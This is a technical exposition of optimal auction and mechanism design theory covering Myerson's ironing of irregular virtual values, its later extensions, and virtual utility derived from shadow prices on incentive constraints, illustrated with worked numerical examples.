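The string runs straight from rank 0 to rank 0.7, passing under the bump at 0.6. Values 1 and 2 therefore both receive an ironed virtual value of 1/7, the average of 1/3 and −1 weighted by their probabilities, while value 3 keeps its virtual value of 3. All three ironed virtual values are positive, so the seller sells to everyone at a price of 1. The expected ironed virtual value is 0.7·(1/7) + 0.3·3 = 1.0, which equals the seller's revenue.

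To see why averaging gives the right answer, compare the two objectives for any probabilities of sale:

expected virtual surplus = expected ironed virtual surplus − (4/35)·(q(2) − q(1)).

In an honest mechanism, q(2) is at least q(1), so the ironed objective is at least as large as revenue. The two are equal when both types are treated the same. The plan that maximises the ironed objective treats them the same, so no honest mechanism earns more revenue than this plan. The coefficient 4/35 is a valid shadow price for the requirement that q(2) be at least q(1). Myerson's general proof has the same form, with the gap between H and G in place of 4/35. Where the gap is positive, G is a straight line, so the ironed virtual value is constant and the optimal auction does not distinguish between the values.

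Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) presents the same construction through the revenue curve, which plots revenue against the fraction of buyers served. A distribution is regular when this curve is concave, and ironing replaces an irregular curve with the lowest concave curve on or above it. (Concavification, in the theory of persuasion, applies the same geometry to beliefs.) In the example, a price of 2 sells 40% of the time and raises 0.8. The seller could instead charge 3 with probability 6/7 and 1 with probability 1/7, which also sells 40% of the time (6/7·0.3 + 1/7·1 = 0.4) but raises about 0.914. The straight stretches of the ironed curve represent such mixtures of prices. Under this mixture, buyers with values 1 and 2 have the same chance of buying, because both buy only when the price is 1.

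With one buyer, Myerson interprets the ironed virtual value as the highest value the seller could place on keeping the object and still be willing to sell to that buyer. In the example, a seller who values the object at 1/7 expects a profit of 6/7 from a price of either 1 or 3. A price of 2 is never best. The best price is 1 when the seller's value is below 1/7, and 3 when it is between 1/7 and 3.

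With two such buyers, Myerson's rule sells to the one with the higher ironed virtual value and breaks ties at random, so a buyer with value 1 is as likely to win as a buyer with value 2. This raises 1.6 on average. If the buyer with the higher value always won, the seller could raise at most 1.52. Using the unironed virtual values would mean selling to a buyer with value 1 over a buyer with value 2. The calculated revenue would then be 1.69, but no incentive-compatible auction can raise that much.

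The same four steps apply to the bidders with values 0.49 and 0.6. Their virtual value drops at ½, and the hull replaces it with a constant of about 0.211 for all values between 0.439 and 0.606, so the two bidders now tie. A seller who faces one such buyer and places no value on the object can ignore the ironing, because the best price is 1/3, well below the ironed interval. Irregularity affects the outcome only if the seller has to compare bidders with values in that interval or values the object at about 0.211.

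### Values with gaps and atoms

Myerson assumed that every value in the range has positive density. Skreta (2007), in *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions*, drops this assumption and allows discrete, continuous and mixed distributions. Regularity fails much more often for discrete and mixed distributions. The first step of the algorithm must also change, because F is flat across a gap and jumps at an atom, so a rank no longer corresponds to exactly one value. With finitely many values, several payment rules can support the same allocation, and a revenue-maximising seller chooses the one with the highest payments.

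Skreta's method solves the problem as if the buyer could have any value in the range, then keeps the solution for the values that can occur. This allows ironing to work directly on the virtual value. Where the virtual value drops, the seller replaces it with a constant over an interval, choosing the constant and the end points so that the expected virtual value over the interval stays the same. If there are several drops, the seller starts with the highest. For the buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3, this immediately gives the weighted average of 1/3 and −1.

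The averaging is sound, but Skreta's worked example leaves out part of the rent. A buyer's value is 1/6 with probability 1/3 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1. Skreta gives the lowest type a virtual value of 1/6, which would be correct if the higher values started immediately above the atom. Here the next value is 1/6 higher, so selling to the lowest type leaves a rent of 1/6 to the higher types, who have total probability 2/3. The virtual value should be 1/6 − (1/6)·(2/3)/(1/3) = −1/6.

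The difference changes the price the seller charges. Ironing Skreta's figures gives a lowest virtual value of 0.054, so a seller facing this buyer alone would always sell, at a price of 1/6, and raise 1/6. A price of ½ sells half the time and raises 1/4. When the rent across the gap is included, ironing groups the value 1/6 with values from 1/3 to about 0.41, at a virtual value of about −0.18. The seller then sells to none of them and charges ½.

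### Single crossing and other kinds of allocation

So far the seller has chosen only a probability of sale. In many problems the seller instead chooses a quality or quantity x, which gives a buyer of type t a benefit u(x, t) before subtracting the payment. The requirement that higher types get more then depends on single crossing, which means that an increase in x is worth more to a higher type.

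Suppose type t gets x and a lower type s gets x′. To keep t from claiming to be s, the extra price of x over x′ must be at most what the change from x′ to x is worth to t. To keep s from claiming to be t, the extra price must be at least what the change is worth to s. The change must therefore be worth at least as much to t as to s. Under single crossing, higher types value increases in x more, so x must be at least x′. The sale of a single object satisfies single crossing automatically, because extra probability of winning is worth v per unit to a buyer with value v. If higher types valued increases in x less, truthful reporting would require x to fall with type.

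Under single crossing, the seller's problem is to choose an allocation x(t) that never falls and maximises the expected value of

J(x, t) = total gains from trade − [(1 − F(t))/f(t)]·∂u(x, t)/∂t.

J is the virtual surplus of type t. For a single object, ∂u/∂t is the probability of sale, and J is that probability times the virtual value, less any cost to the seller. Ironing then requires only one number per type. In general, one number may not be enough, because the value of allocating slightly more to a type depends on how much that type already receives.

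*Ironing without control* (Toikka, 2011) extends ironing to such problems with a generalised virtual surplus. The ordinary virtual surplus accounts for the gains from trade and the rent left to higher types. The generalised version also includes the effect that serving one type has on others through the requirement that x never fall. Toikka's method assumes only that x never falls, while optimal control, the usual alternative, typically also assumes that x has no jumps, because its choice variable is the rate at which x changes.

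The easier case is a separable virtual surplus, which has the form

J(x, t) = a(x)·k(t) + b(x) + l(t), with a(x) strictly increasing.

The allocation and the type interact only through the product a(x)·k(t), so it is enough to apply Myerson's four steps to k(t). An example is a monopolist who chooses quality x at cost c(x), where J is x times the virtual value, minus c(x). If the buyer values quality at 1, 2 or 3 per unit and quality costs x²/2, pointwise maximisation sets each type's quality equal to its virtual value, or to zero if that is negative. The resulting qualities are 1/3, 0 and 3, which are not incentive compatible because quality falls from the first type to the second. Using ironed virtual values instead gives qualities of 1/7, 1/7 and 3. The ironed virtual values are the same as for the single object and do not depend on the cost function.

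Toikka's main result covers any virtual surplus that is concave in x, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before. The seller irons each unit separately. At a given x, the marginal contribution of x is a function of the type. The seller cumulates this function over types, takes the convex hull and differentiates. Adding up these ironed contributions from 0 to x, and adding J(0, t), gives the generalised virtual surplus. The virtual surplus is concave in x if the total gains from trade are concave in x and ∂u/∂t is convex in x.

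One theorem on ironing establishes that the highest expected virtual surplus from any allocation that never falls as the type rises equals the highest expected generalised virtual surplus from any allocation at all. The seller can therefore calculate the value of the best mechanism by maximising generalised virtual surplus separately for each type.

The second theorem concerns which maximisers the seller can use. If each type has a single best allocation, with at most countably many exceptions, choosing it gives an optimal rule. If more types have ties, the seller can choose the largest best allocation for every type, or the smallest for every type, and either rule is optimal. Every optimal rule lies between these two and picks a maximiser for almost every type. But a rule can meet both conditions, and never give a higher type a smaller allocation, without being optimal. Suppose the seller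 values the object at 1/7 and the buyer values it at 1, 2 or 3, as in the earlier example. Selling to a buyer with value 1 or 2 adds zero to the ironed objective, so refusing value 1 and serving values 2 and 3 maximises it. The buyer has no reason to misreport under this rule, which is just a price of 2, but the profit is about 0.743 instead of 0.857. The ironed objective exceeds the rule's profit by 4/35 because the rule separates values 1 and 2, which it should treat alike.

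Toikka gives the example of a restaurant whose keenest customers are also the most demanding. Types are uniform on [0,1], and a customer of type t values quality x at x·(t² + 1/6). Quality up to 1 costs nothing to provide, and higher quality costs ½(t + 1)(x − 1)². Each unit of quality up to 1 adds 3t² − 2t + 1/6 to the virtual surplus. This is positive for types below about 0.10 and above about 0.57, so pointwise maximisation would serve both groups and exclude the types between them. Ironing replaces this contribution with −1/12 for every type below ½. The optimal menu therefore excludes everyone below about 0.57, where quality jumps from 0 to 1, and follows the pointwise solution for higher types. Because of the jump, the standard use of optimal control does not cover this problem.

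### Why concavity matters

The method can fail when the virtual surplus is neither separable nor concave in the allocation. Toikka's (2011) *Supplementary Material to "Ironing Without Control"* gives a counterexample with three allocations, 0, 1 and 2, and types uniform on [0,1]. The virtual surplus is 0 from no units, 1 − 15t² from one unit and 2t − 1 from two. It is not concave for the highest type, because the first unit lowers it by 14 and the second raises it by 15.

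Pointwise maximisation gives one unit to types below about 0.26, none to types from there to ½, and two to the rest. Ironing each unit separately replaces the first unit's contribution with −4 for every type. The resulting rule gives nothing to types below about 0.57 and two units to types above, and yields an expected virtual surplus of about 0.245. A better rule gives one unit to types below about 0.30 and two units to the rest, and yields about 0.375.

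Ironing fails here because it evaluates the first unit as if high types had to stop at one. If a low type gets one unit, every higher type must get at least one, and giving high types exactly one greatly reduces virtual surplus. But the seller can avoid this loss by giving them two. If virtual surplus is concave, a second unit can't make up for a harmful first one, because it reduces virtual surplus by at least as much. When the constraint forces a type's allocation up, it is then best to raise it only as far as required.

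Tokarski shows in *Ironing Without Concavification* that a different method works under a weaker condition: each type's virtual surplus must be single-peaked in x, so that moving closer to the type's best allocation never lowers it. The seller starts from the pointwise solution, flattens it wherever it falls, and extends each flat stretch over any neighboring types whose allocations would otherwise break monotonicity. The seller then only has to choose the level of each flat stretch. For the buyer worth 1, 2 or 3, the pointwise solution sells to 1 and 3 but not 2, so the seller gives values 1 and 2 the same probability y. Revenue is 0.9 + 0.1y, which is highest at y = 1.

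Tokarski's result also covers discrete allocations, provided that an optimal rule exists and the pointwise solution changes direction only finitely often. However, the seller has to choose the levels of the flat stretches together, so there is no new objective to maximise separately for each type. The result doesn't cover Toikka's counterexample, because the virtual surplus there doesn't have a single peak. For a type of 0.4, it is 0 from no units, −1.4 from one and −0.2 from two.

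### Regularity depends on the objective

A distribution that is regular for a seller who wants revenue may be irregular for one who wants something else. Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, consider a designer who gains ω(v) from each unit that goes to a buyer with value v, plus ρ for each dollar the buyer pays. Here ω never falls as v rises. If φ(v) is the ordinary virtual value, the generalised virtual value is

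ω(v) + ρ·φ(v).

Revenue corresponds to ω(v) = 0 and ρ = 1, and total welfare to ω(v) = v and ρ = 0. For welfare, the generalised virtual value is the true value, so every distribution is regular. If ρ ≥ 0, a distribution that is regular for revenue is also regular for the combined objective, because the sum of two nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing.

The converse is false. Suppose the designer puts weight ρ on revenue and 1 − ρ on welfare. The generalised virtual values of the buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3 are then 1 − 2ρ/3, 2 − 3ρ and 3. The second is at least as high as the first when ρ is at most 3/7, so the designer then needs no ironing for this buyer, although a designer who cares only about revenue does.

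The analysis changes more if the designer wants buyers to keep as much as possible and treats their payments as a loss. Then ω(v) = v and ρ = −1, and the generalised virtual value is (1 − F(v))/f(v), the reciprocal of the hazard rate. Under the monotone hazard rate condition, this expression never rises. Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, show that it then irons to a constant, so the best mechanism gives the object away by a lottery with equal chances for all buyers. If the hazard rate never rises, no ironing is necessary and the best mechanism is a second-price auction.

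The difference appears with just two bidders. If values are uniform on [0,1], a free lottery leaves the winner 1/2 on average. In a second-price auction, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays the lower value. These average 2/3 and 1/3, so the winner keeps only 1/3 on average. With the power law in the table above, large values are common enough that selecting the higher bidder outweighs the payment, and the winner keeps an average of 4/3 in the auction and 1 in the lottery. With exponential values, the hazard rate is constant and the winner keeps an average of 1 in both mechanisms. All three distributions are regular for revenue.

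These results assume that buyers can lie freely. Berzack and colleagues study buyers who can't, for example because they refuse any bid that might leave them with a loss. Honest bidding then no longer requires higher types to get more. Suppose a seller has two units, and a buyer's value per unit is between 5 and 7. A buyer who bids below 6 gets both units for 10, while one who bids 6 or more gets one unit and pays either 6 or nothing, with equal probability. A buyer with value 5 would gain on average by bidding 6, but might have to pay 6 for a unit worth 5, and so bids honestly.

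Berzack and colleagues prove that such limits don't help a designer with a non-negative ρ, as long as higher types can do whatever lower types can and there is no fixed cap on spending. Maximising the ironed virtual value is still optimal, even for irregular distributions. The limits can help a designer who wants buyers to keep more. With three bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the lottery leaves them ½ in total on average. The designer can instead give the object to the highest bidder and occasionally charge that bidder's full bid, with the probability set so that the average payment is a tenth of the second-highest bid. Bidders who refuse to risk a loss then won't overbid to win, so they bid honestly and keep 0.7 in total on average.

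Regularity can depend on the number of units. If buyers can't go into debt at any point, a designer with m units can charge enough for the first unit to deter buyers with lower values, then give away the rest. For a designer who maximises buyers' surplus, Berzack and colleagues' generalised virtual value is then v − φ(v)/m. With uniform values on [0,1], this equals (1 − 2/m)·v + 1/m, which falls with v for one unit, is constant for two, and rises for three or more.

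## Virtual utility built from the prices of incentive constraints

For the irregular buyer with value 1, 2 or 3, the ironed virtual values came from a shadow price of 4/35 on a single constraint, which requires that a buyer with value 2 get the object at least as often as one with value 1. Myerson's general construction assigns a separate shadow price to every truth-telling constraint. It works even if types have no natural order and nobody pays money, and it lets the designer care about several people's payoffs at once.

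The construction comes from Myerson's work in the early 1980s on how people with private information reach agreements. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, studies a designer who also has private information, which the choice of mechanism may reveal. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalises John Nash's bargaining solution and measures fairness and efficiency in virtual utility. His 1991 book discusses the idea at greater length.

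### Collecting the terms

Take one participant with finitely many types. Type t has probability f(t) and gets a payoff u(d, t) from outcome d, which may include a payment. After a report of t, the mechanism picks outcome d with probability μ(d|t). An honest type t expects

U(t) = Σ μ(d|t)·u(d, t),

and a type t that claims to be s expects

U(s|t) = Σ μ(d|s)·u(d, t),

with both sums running over outcomes. The truth-telling constraint is U(t) ≥ U(s|t).

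The designer gives type t's payoff a weight κ(t), and charges a price α(s|t) for each unit that type t would gain by claiming to be s. This participant's part of the Lagrangian is

Σ κ(t)·U(t) + Σ Σ α(s|t)·[U(t) − U(s|t)],

where the first sum runs over types and the double sum over pairs of types.

The outcome that follows a report of t enters this expression in three ways. It determines the honest payoff of type t, which has weight κ(t). It also enters every constraint that keeps type t honest, because a better honest payoff makes lying less attractive, and this adds α(s|t) for each possible lie s. Finally, it enters every constraint that keeps another type s from claiming to be t, with a minus sign, because a liar gets whatever type t would have got. Collecting the three and dividing by f(t) gives

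V(d, t) = { [κ(t) + Σ α(s|t)]·u(d, t) − Σ α(t|s)·u(d, s) } / f(t).

The virtual utility V(d, t) of type t from outcome d is the type's own utility, scaled up, minus the utilities that other types would get from the same outcome, each weighted by a multiplier. The Lagrangian is the average of V(d, t) over types and outcomes. With several participants, it is the average of the sum of their virtual utilities.

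Type s jeopardises type t if α(t|s) is positive, which means the designer has to worry about s claiming to be t. If no type jeopardises t, its virtual utility is just a multiple of its real utility. Otherwise, virtual utility exaggerates how t differs from the types that jeopardise it. An outcome that t likes and s dislikes counts for more than its real worth to t, because it also discourages s from claiming to be t.

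Salamanca Lugo's *An Egalitarian Value for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* restates the formula for any number of participants, whose types may be correlated. Each subtracted utility is then also multiplied by a ratio: the probability that type s assigns to the other participants' types divided by the probability that type t assigns to them. The ratio is 1 when types are independent.

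Two further rules make the formula easier to use. If staying out is worth zero, a price on the participation constraint of type t multiplies U(t), so it simply adds to κ(t). And if participants can pay each other any amount, a dollar must have the same virtual worth whoever holds it and whatever their type. Otherwise, the designer could raise total virtual utility without limit by moving money around, and the prices would give no bound at all. When types are independent and everyone values money one for one, setting that common worth to 1 gives

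κ(t) + Σ α(s|t) − Σ α(t|s) = f(t) for every type t.

In the examples with transferable money below, this money condition determines most of the multipliers.

### The theorem

A mechanism is incentive efficient if it satisfies the truth-telling constraints and no other mechanism that satisfies them makes some type of some participant better off without making any other type worse off. Bengt Holmström and Myerson introduced this standard in 1983. Myerson stresses in his Nobel lecture that it applies to the whole rule linking outcomes to information, whereas classical efficiency applies to a single allocation.

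The theorem states that a mechanism satisfying the truth-telling constraints is incentive efficient if and only if there are positive weights κ and non-negative prices α for which two conditions hold:

1. For every combination of types, the mechanism picks only outcomes that maximise the participants' total virtual utility.
2. Every truth-telling constraint with a positive price holds with equality (complementary slackness).

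Salamanca Lugo uses a weaker standard, under which a mechanism is efficient if no alternative makes every type better off. Some of the weights may then be zero.

The two conditions are enough because no honest mechanism has a higher weighted payoff than one that meets them. Any honest mechanism's weighted payoff is at most its total virtual utility, because slack in a priced constraint can only add to virtual utility. The first condition ensures that this total is no higher than that of the mechanism meeting both conditions, and the second makes that mechanism's total virtual utility equal its weighted payoff. An honest mechanism that helped some type without hurting another, relative to this one, would have a higher weighted payoff, so no such mechanism exists.

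The converse relies on linearity. The honest mechanisms form a convex set with finitely many flat faces, so every efficient one maximises a weighted sum of payoffs for some positive weights. Strong duality for linear programmes then implies that the prices of the incentive constraints exist.

The proof also shows how to find the prices. For given weights, each choice of prices α gives an upper bound on the weighted payoff, equal to the expected value of the highest total virtual utility. The best prices minimise this bound, and finding them is a linear programme.

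### A seller of good or bad quality

Rasmusen (2005), in *Myerson Mechanism Design*, works through an example from Myerson's 1991 book. A seller has 100 units of a good and knows its quality, but the buyer does not. With probability 0.2 the quality is good, and each unit is worth $40 to the seller and $50 to the buyer. With probability 0.8 it is bad, and each unit is worth $20 to the seller and $30 to the buyer. At either quality, trade would give the two sides a combined gain of $10 per unit.

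The buyer and seller can't always trade all 100 units. If they did so whatever the seller reported, both types of seller would have to receive the same payment, since otherwise the type with the lower payment would lie. A good seller would need at least $40 per unit, but an average unit is worth only 0.2·50 + 0.8·30 = $34 to the buyer.

Myerson's introduction to Bayesian games gives a plan that separates the two types. A bad seller sells everything at $30 per unit, and a good seller sells one third of the stock at $50 per unit. An honest bad seller gains $10 per unit of stock. A bad seller who claims to be good gains $30 per unit on a third of the stock, which also averages $10 per unit of stock, so the bad seller's incentive constraint holds with equality. A good seller gains $10 per unit on a third of the stock and would lose money by selling at $30.

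Only the bad type jeopardises the good one. Let α be the price on that constraint, and give the buyer's payoff a weight of 1. The money condition makes the weights 0.8 − α for the bad type and 0.2 + α for the good type. If the good seller sells a share x of the stock for a payment y per unit of stock, virtual utility is

[(0.2 + α)·(y − 40x) − α·(y − 20x)] / 0.2 = y − (40 + 100α)·x.

The good seller's virtual reservation price is therefore 40 + 100α. Myerson's plan sells some good units but not all of them. That can maximise total virtual utility only if the virtual gain from selling them is zero, so the virtual reservation price must equal the buyer's $50. This gives α = 0.1 and weights of 0.7 for the bad type and 0.3 for the good. With these numbers, the good type's virtual utility is

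1.5·(y − 40x) − 0.5·(y − 20x) = y − 50x.

Giving up the unit costs the good seller $40 but would cost a bad seller only $20. The formula exaggerates this difference by adding half of it to the good seller's reservation price, which gives a virtual reservation price of $50. No type jeopardises the bad seller, so the bad seller's virtual reservation price stays at $20.

Under these prices, total virtual utility is highest when a bad seller sells everything, and it does not depend on how much a good seller sells. Any honest plan in which a bad seller sells everything and neither gains nor loses by lying is therefore incentive efficient. Rasmusen discusses two other such plans, which appear with Myerson's in the first three rows of the table. The last two rows show what goes wrong when the bad seller's incentive constraint is slack or violated. All figures are in dollars per unit of stock, and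 the buyer breaks even on average in every row.

| Bad seller | Good seller | Bad seller's payoff | Good seller's payoff | Bad seller's gain from lying | Weighted payoff | Total virtual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sells all at 30 | sells 1/3 at 50 | 10 | 3.33 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| sells all at 28 | keeps all, receives 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| sells all at 31.43 | sells 4/7 at 40 | 11.43 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
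| sells all at 30 | keeps all, receives 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 7 | 8 |
| sells all at 30 | sells all at 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 |

In the fourth row, a bad seller would lose $10 by lying. The Lagrangian adds 0.1 for each dollar of this slack, which raises the total from a weighted payoff of 7 to a virtual utility of 8. The plan in the last row has the highest weighted payoff, 10, but a bad seller would gain $20 by lying, so the Lagrangian subtracts 2 and virtual utility is again 8. All five plans maximise total virtual utility, but only the first three are both honest and consistent with complementary slackness.

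### Whose payoff counts

The first three plans tie only when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A seller who did not yet know the quality would weight the types by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, which makes the three plans worth 8.67, 8 and 9.14 per unit of stock. Rasmusen states that the first plan gives the seller the highest average payoff, but the third gives more. The first is best only among plans in which the buyer breaks even at each quality separately.

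The virtual reservation price also changes with the weights. Suppose the buyer designs the contract to maximise their own profit, and a seller who already knows the quality can refuse it. The seller's payoff then gets weight only through the prices of the participation constraints. Only the good type's participation constraint has a positive price, so the money condition gives the bad type a weight of 0 and the good type a weight of 1, with α = 0.8. The virtual reservation price of a good unit is then 40 + 100·0.8 = $120, which exceeds the $50 it is worth to the buyer. The buyer therefore buys only bad units, at $20 each, and makes $800.

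Rasmusen reaches the same contract by substitution. Suppose the buyer offers $40 for good units. Paying a bad seller an extra dollar per unit lets the buyer include five more good units in the contract without tempting the bad seller to lie. The extra dollar per unit costs $100 when quality is bad, or $80 on average. The five good units bring a profit of $50 when quality is good, or $10 on average. The buyer therefore does best to buy no good units.

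A seller who already knows the quality and proposes the contract has a harder choice. A good seller likes the second of the three plans best and a bad seller likes the third, but proposing a favourite would reveal the quality. More generally, a designer can hide private information only by choosing the same mechanism whatever that information is, but different types want different mechanisms. Myerson set out to resolve this dilemma in 1983.

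In Rasmusen's version of this game, the seller proposes the first plan at either quality. If both types were expected to propose the second plan, a bad seller could instead offer the buyer slightly better terms than the first plan, at $29.99 and $49.99. The buyer would profit at either quality, and so would accept regardless of their beliefs about the seller. The bad seller would earn nearly $10 per unit instead of $8. If both types were expected to propose the third plan, a good seller could gain by making the same offer.

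Myerson's plan also depends on commitment. Once a good seller has sold a third of the stock, both sides know the quality and could gain $10 on each remaining unit. As Rasmusen notes, if they could then trade those units, a bad seller would claim to be good, sell a third at the high price and then sell the rest.

### The mediator's plans

The example of the seller, buyer and mediator from Myerson's lecture shows how the prices work when both sides have private information. Each trader is equally likely to be eager or reluctant. The seller values the item at $0 if eager and $80 if reluctant, and the buyer values it at $100 if eager and $20 if reluctant. As before, an eager trader who meets a reluctant one trades with probability q, for a profit of y. Eager traders have an incentive to be honest only if q is at most 25/(50 − y).

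The mediator's original plan had y = 20, which made trade as likely as possible but left reluctant traders with nothing. Myerson gives two other plans that are better for them.

| Eager trader's profit y against a reluctant one | Chance q of that trade | Expected profit of an eager type | Expected profit of a reluctant type | Average over both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5/6 | 33.33 | 0 | 16.67 |
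| 10 | 5/8 | 28.13 | 3.13 | 15.63 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 5 | 15 |

Someone who doesn't yet know their type prefers the first plan, while someone who knows they are reluctant prefers the last. All three plans are incentive efficient, and we can prove this for each with the same multipliers.

On each side, the eager type jeopardises the reluctant one. With a price of 1/8 on each of these two constraints, the money condition gives each eager type a weight of 3/8 and each reluctant type a weight of 5/8. A reluctant seller who trades at price r then has a virtual utility of

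1.25·(r − 80) − 0.25·(r − 0) = r − 100,

so the reservation price rises from $80 to $100. In the same way, the reluctant buyer's value falls from $20 to $0. An eager trader's virtual utility equals their real utility.

Trade between an eager and a reluctant trader now has a virtual gain of zero, so an efficient plan can let it fail some of the time. The virtual gain is $100 when both traders are eager and -$100 when both are reluctant. Each plan in the table maximizes the virtual gain in all these cases and makes the eager type indifferent between lying and telling the truth. All three plans also give each side a weighted payoff of 12.5, which in the second plan is calculated as 3/8·28.125 + 5/8·3.125.

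Fairness in virtual utility singles out one of the three plans, which efficiency alone does not. Myerson characterises his bargaining solution as an honest mechanism that is both efficient and equitable in some virtual utility scales. With two people who get nothing if they disagree, a mechanism is equitable if each type expects half of the total virtual utility available. An eager trader meets another eager one half the time, so the expected total is $50 and the fair share is $25. A reluctant trader's expected total is zero. Only the plan with y = 0 gives both types their fair shares. Eager traders get $25, and reluctant ones get a virtual utility of 1.25·5 − 0.25·25 = 0, although their real expected profit is $5.

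### Tempting actions instead of tempted types

The same construction works for hidden actions. Suppose a mediator recommends an action to each person, and let β(e|a) be the price on the obedience constraint that someone told to do a should not do e instead. Myerson defines this person's virtual utility, when the others follow their own recommendations, as

V(a) = κ·u(a) + Σ β(e|a)·[u(a) − u(e)],

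with the sum running over the alternative actions e. Action e jeopardises action a if β(e|a) is positive. With hidden types, the designer subtracts what a different type would get from the same outcome. With hidden actions, the designer subtracts what the same person would get from a different action. The theorem carries over with β in place of α: a plan that people will obey is incentive efficient exactly when it maximises total virtual utility for some positive weights and non-negative prices, and every priced obedience constraint holds with equality.

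The manager from Myerson's lecture, who invests 50 in a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds, gives a simple case. With a reward of w for success, diligence pays the manager ½w − 25 on average and abuse of the position pays ¼w − 7.5. The shadow prices were 2 for obedience and zero for participation. The investors care only about their own profit, so the manager's weight κ is also zero. The manager's virtual utility from diligence is therefore

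2·[(½w − 25) − (¼w − 7.5)] = ½w − 35.

The investors' expected profit is 45 − ½w. When we add the manager's virtual utility, the wage w cancels and leaves 10, which is what the investors earn at the required wage of 70. The project's real expected surplus is 20, and the other 10 is the rent that keeps the manager diligent.

If the manager's stake is any amount A below 60, instead of 50, the same calculation gives a total of A − 40. The investors should therefore turn the project down if the manager can put up less than 40, even though the project would create a surplus of 20 with a diligent manager.

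Myerson also lets the investors punish the manager for failure in a way that costs the manager z and benefits nobody. For a stake of 50, the best contract pays 60 for success and imposes a punishment of 10 for failure. Both constraints now hold with equality, with a price of 1 on obedience and ½ on participation, so κ is ½. The manager's virtual utility becomes

½·[½w − ½(50 + z)] + [¼w + ¼(50 + z) − 30] = ½w − 30.

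The punishment no longer appears in the total. It hurts a diligent manager who fails, but an abusive manager fails more often and suffers more, and at these prices the two effects cancel. The total rises from 10 to 15, and 15 is the investors' new profit. The manager's expected gain falls to zero.

### Recovering the auction formula

A buyer's virtual value is the special case of virtual utility in which the designer is a seller who cares only about revenue. The seller puts no weight on the utility of any buyer type, so κ consists only of the prices of the participation constraints. Suppose the buyer values the object at 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. We guess that only the lowest type's participation constraint binds. We also guess that, of the six truth-telling constraints, only the two adjacent downward ones matter, which stop a buyer with value 3 from claiming 2 and a buyer with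 value 2 from claiming 1.

The money condition then gives the prices one at a time, starting from the top:

- No type claims to be 3, so the price on value 3 claiming 2 must equal the probability of value 3, which is 1/3.
- For value 2, the price on claiming 1 must exceed that by another 1/3, so it is 2/3.
- For value 1, the participation price must exceed that by another 1/3, so it is 1.

The price of each incentive constraint is the probability that the buyer's value is at least as high as that of the type the constraint applies to. This equals the expected revenue the seller would gain if the constraint were relaxed by one dollar. If a buyer with value 2 needed one dollar less to be willing to report 2 instead of 1, the seller could charge that buyer a dollar more. Reporting 2 would then be less attractive to a buyer with value 3, so the seller could charge that buyer a dollar more too.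 The seller would therefore gain a dollar when the value is 2 or 3, which happens with probability 2/3.

Putting these prices into the definition of virtual utility, and leaving out the payment, gives the virtual values:

| Value | Own value times its multipliers | Minus the value of the type that jeopardises it | Divided by 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1·1 | 2/3·2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2/3·2 | 1/3·3 | 1 |
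| 3 | 1/3·3 | none | 3 |

Maximising virtual surplus means selling to buyers with values 2 and 3, which gives 1/3·(1 + 3) = 4/3. A price of 2 does this and sells two thirds of the time, so it raises 4/3. It also satisfies every constraint, and those with positive shadow prices hold with equality. A buyer with value 3 gets the same terms by claiming to have value 2, and a buyer with value 2 gets zero surplus whether they report truthfully or claim to have value 1. The guess was therefore right. Prices of 1 and 3 each raise only 1.

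The same calculation works for any list of values. If P is the probability of a value above v, the price on type v claiming to be the next type down is f(v) + P, and the price on the next type up claiming to be v is P. The virtual value is therefore

[(f(v) + P)·v − P·(next value)] / f(v) = v − (next value − v)·P/f(v),

which is the formula for separate values used earlier. As the gaps between values shrink, the probability of each value becomes roughly the density times the gap. The gap cancels, leaving v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). Myerson's 1981 derivation added up rents from the lowest type to the highest, while the multipliers add up probabilities from the highest type down. The two calculations correspond to the two orders of integration in the revenue identity.

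### Pricing the upward constraint

The same guess fails for the irregular buyer, whose values 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The downward constraint that stops a buyer with value 2 from claiming value 1 has a price of 0.4, and the one that stops a buyer with value 3 from claiming value 2 has a price of 0.3. The resulting virtual values are 1/3, −1 and 3. The maximum of the priced problem is 1.1, above the highest feasible revenue of 1.0, because the guess puts no price on the upward constraint that stops a buyer with value 1 from claiming value 2.

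Let γ be a price on value 1 claiming to be 2. To keep the money condition, the price on value 2 claiming to be 1 has to rise by the same amount, to 0.4 + γ. The two constraints are

2·q(2) − p(2) ≥ 2·q(1) − p(1) and q(1) − p(1) ≥ q(2) − p(2).

Adding the two incentive constraints between values 1 and 2 cancels the payments and leaves q(2) ≥ q(1). Raising both prices by γ therefore adds γ·(q(2) − q(1)) to the Lagrangian, which penalizes a probability of sale that is lower at value 2 than at value 1. The virtual values for values 1 and 2 become (0.2 − γ)/0.6 and (γ − 0.1)/0.1, and the virtual value for value 3 remains 3.

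| Price γ on value 1 claiming 2 | Virtual value of 1 | Virtual value of 2 | Priced problem, one buyer | Priced problem, two buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.69 |
| 0.05 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.61 |
| 4/35 ≈ 0.114 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| 0.15 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 1.625 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.66 |
| 0.3 | −1/6 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.79 |

With one buyer, any γ from 0.1 to 0.2 brings the bound down to the true optimum of 1.0. Strictly between those two values of γ, all three virtual values are positive, so pointwise maximisation sells to everyone, and charging a price of 1 achieves this without giving the buyer a reason to misreport. The virtual values of 1 and 2 don't have to be averaged or equal for the seller to make the right decision. At γ = 0.15, they are 1/12 and 1/2.

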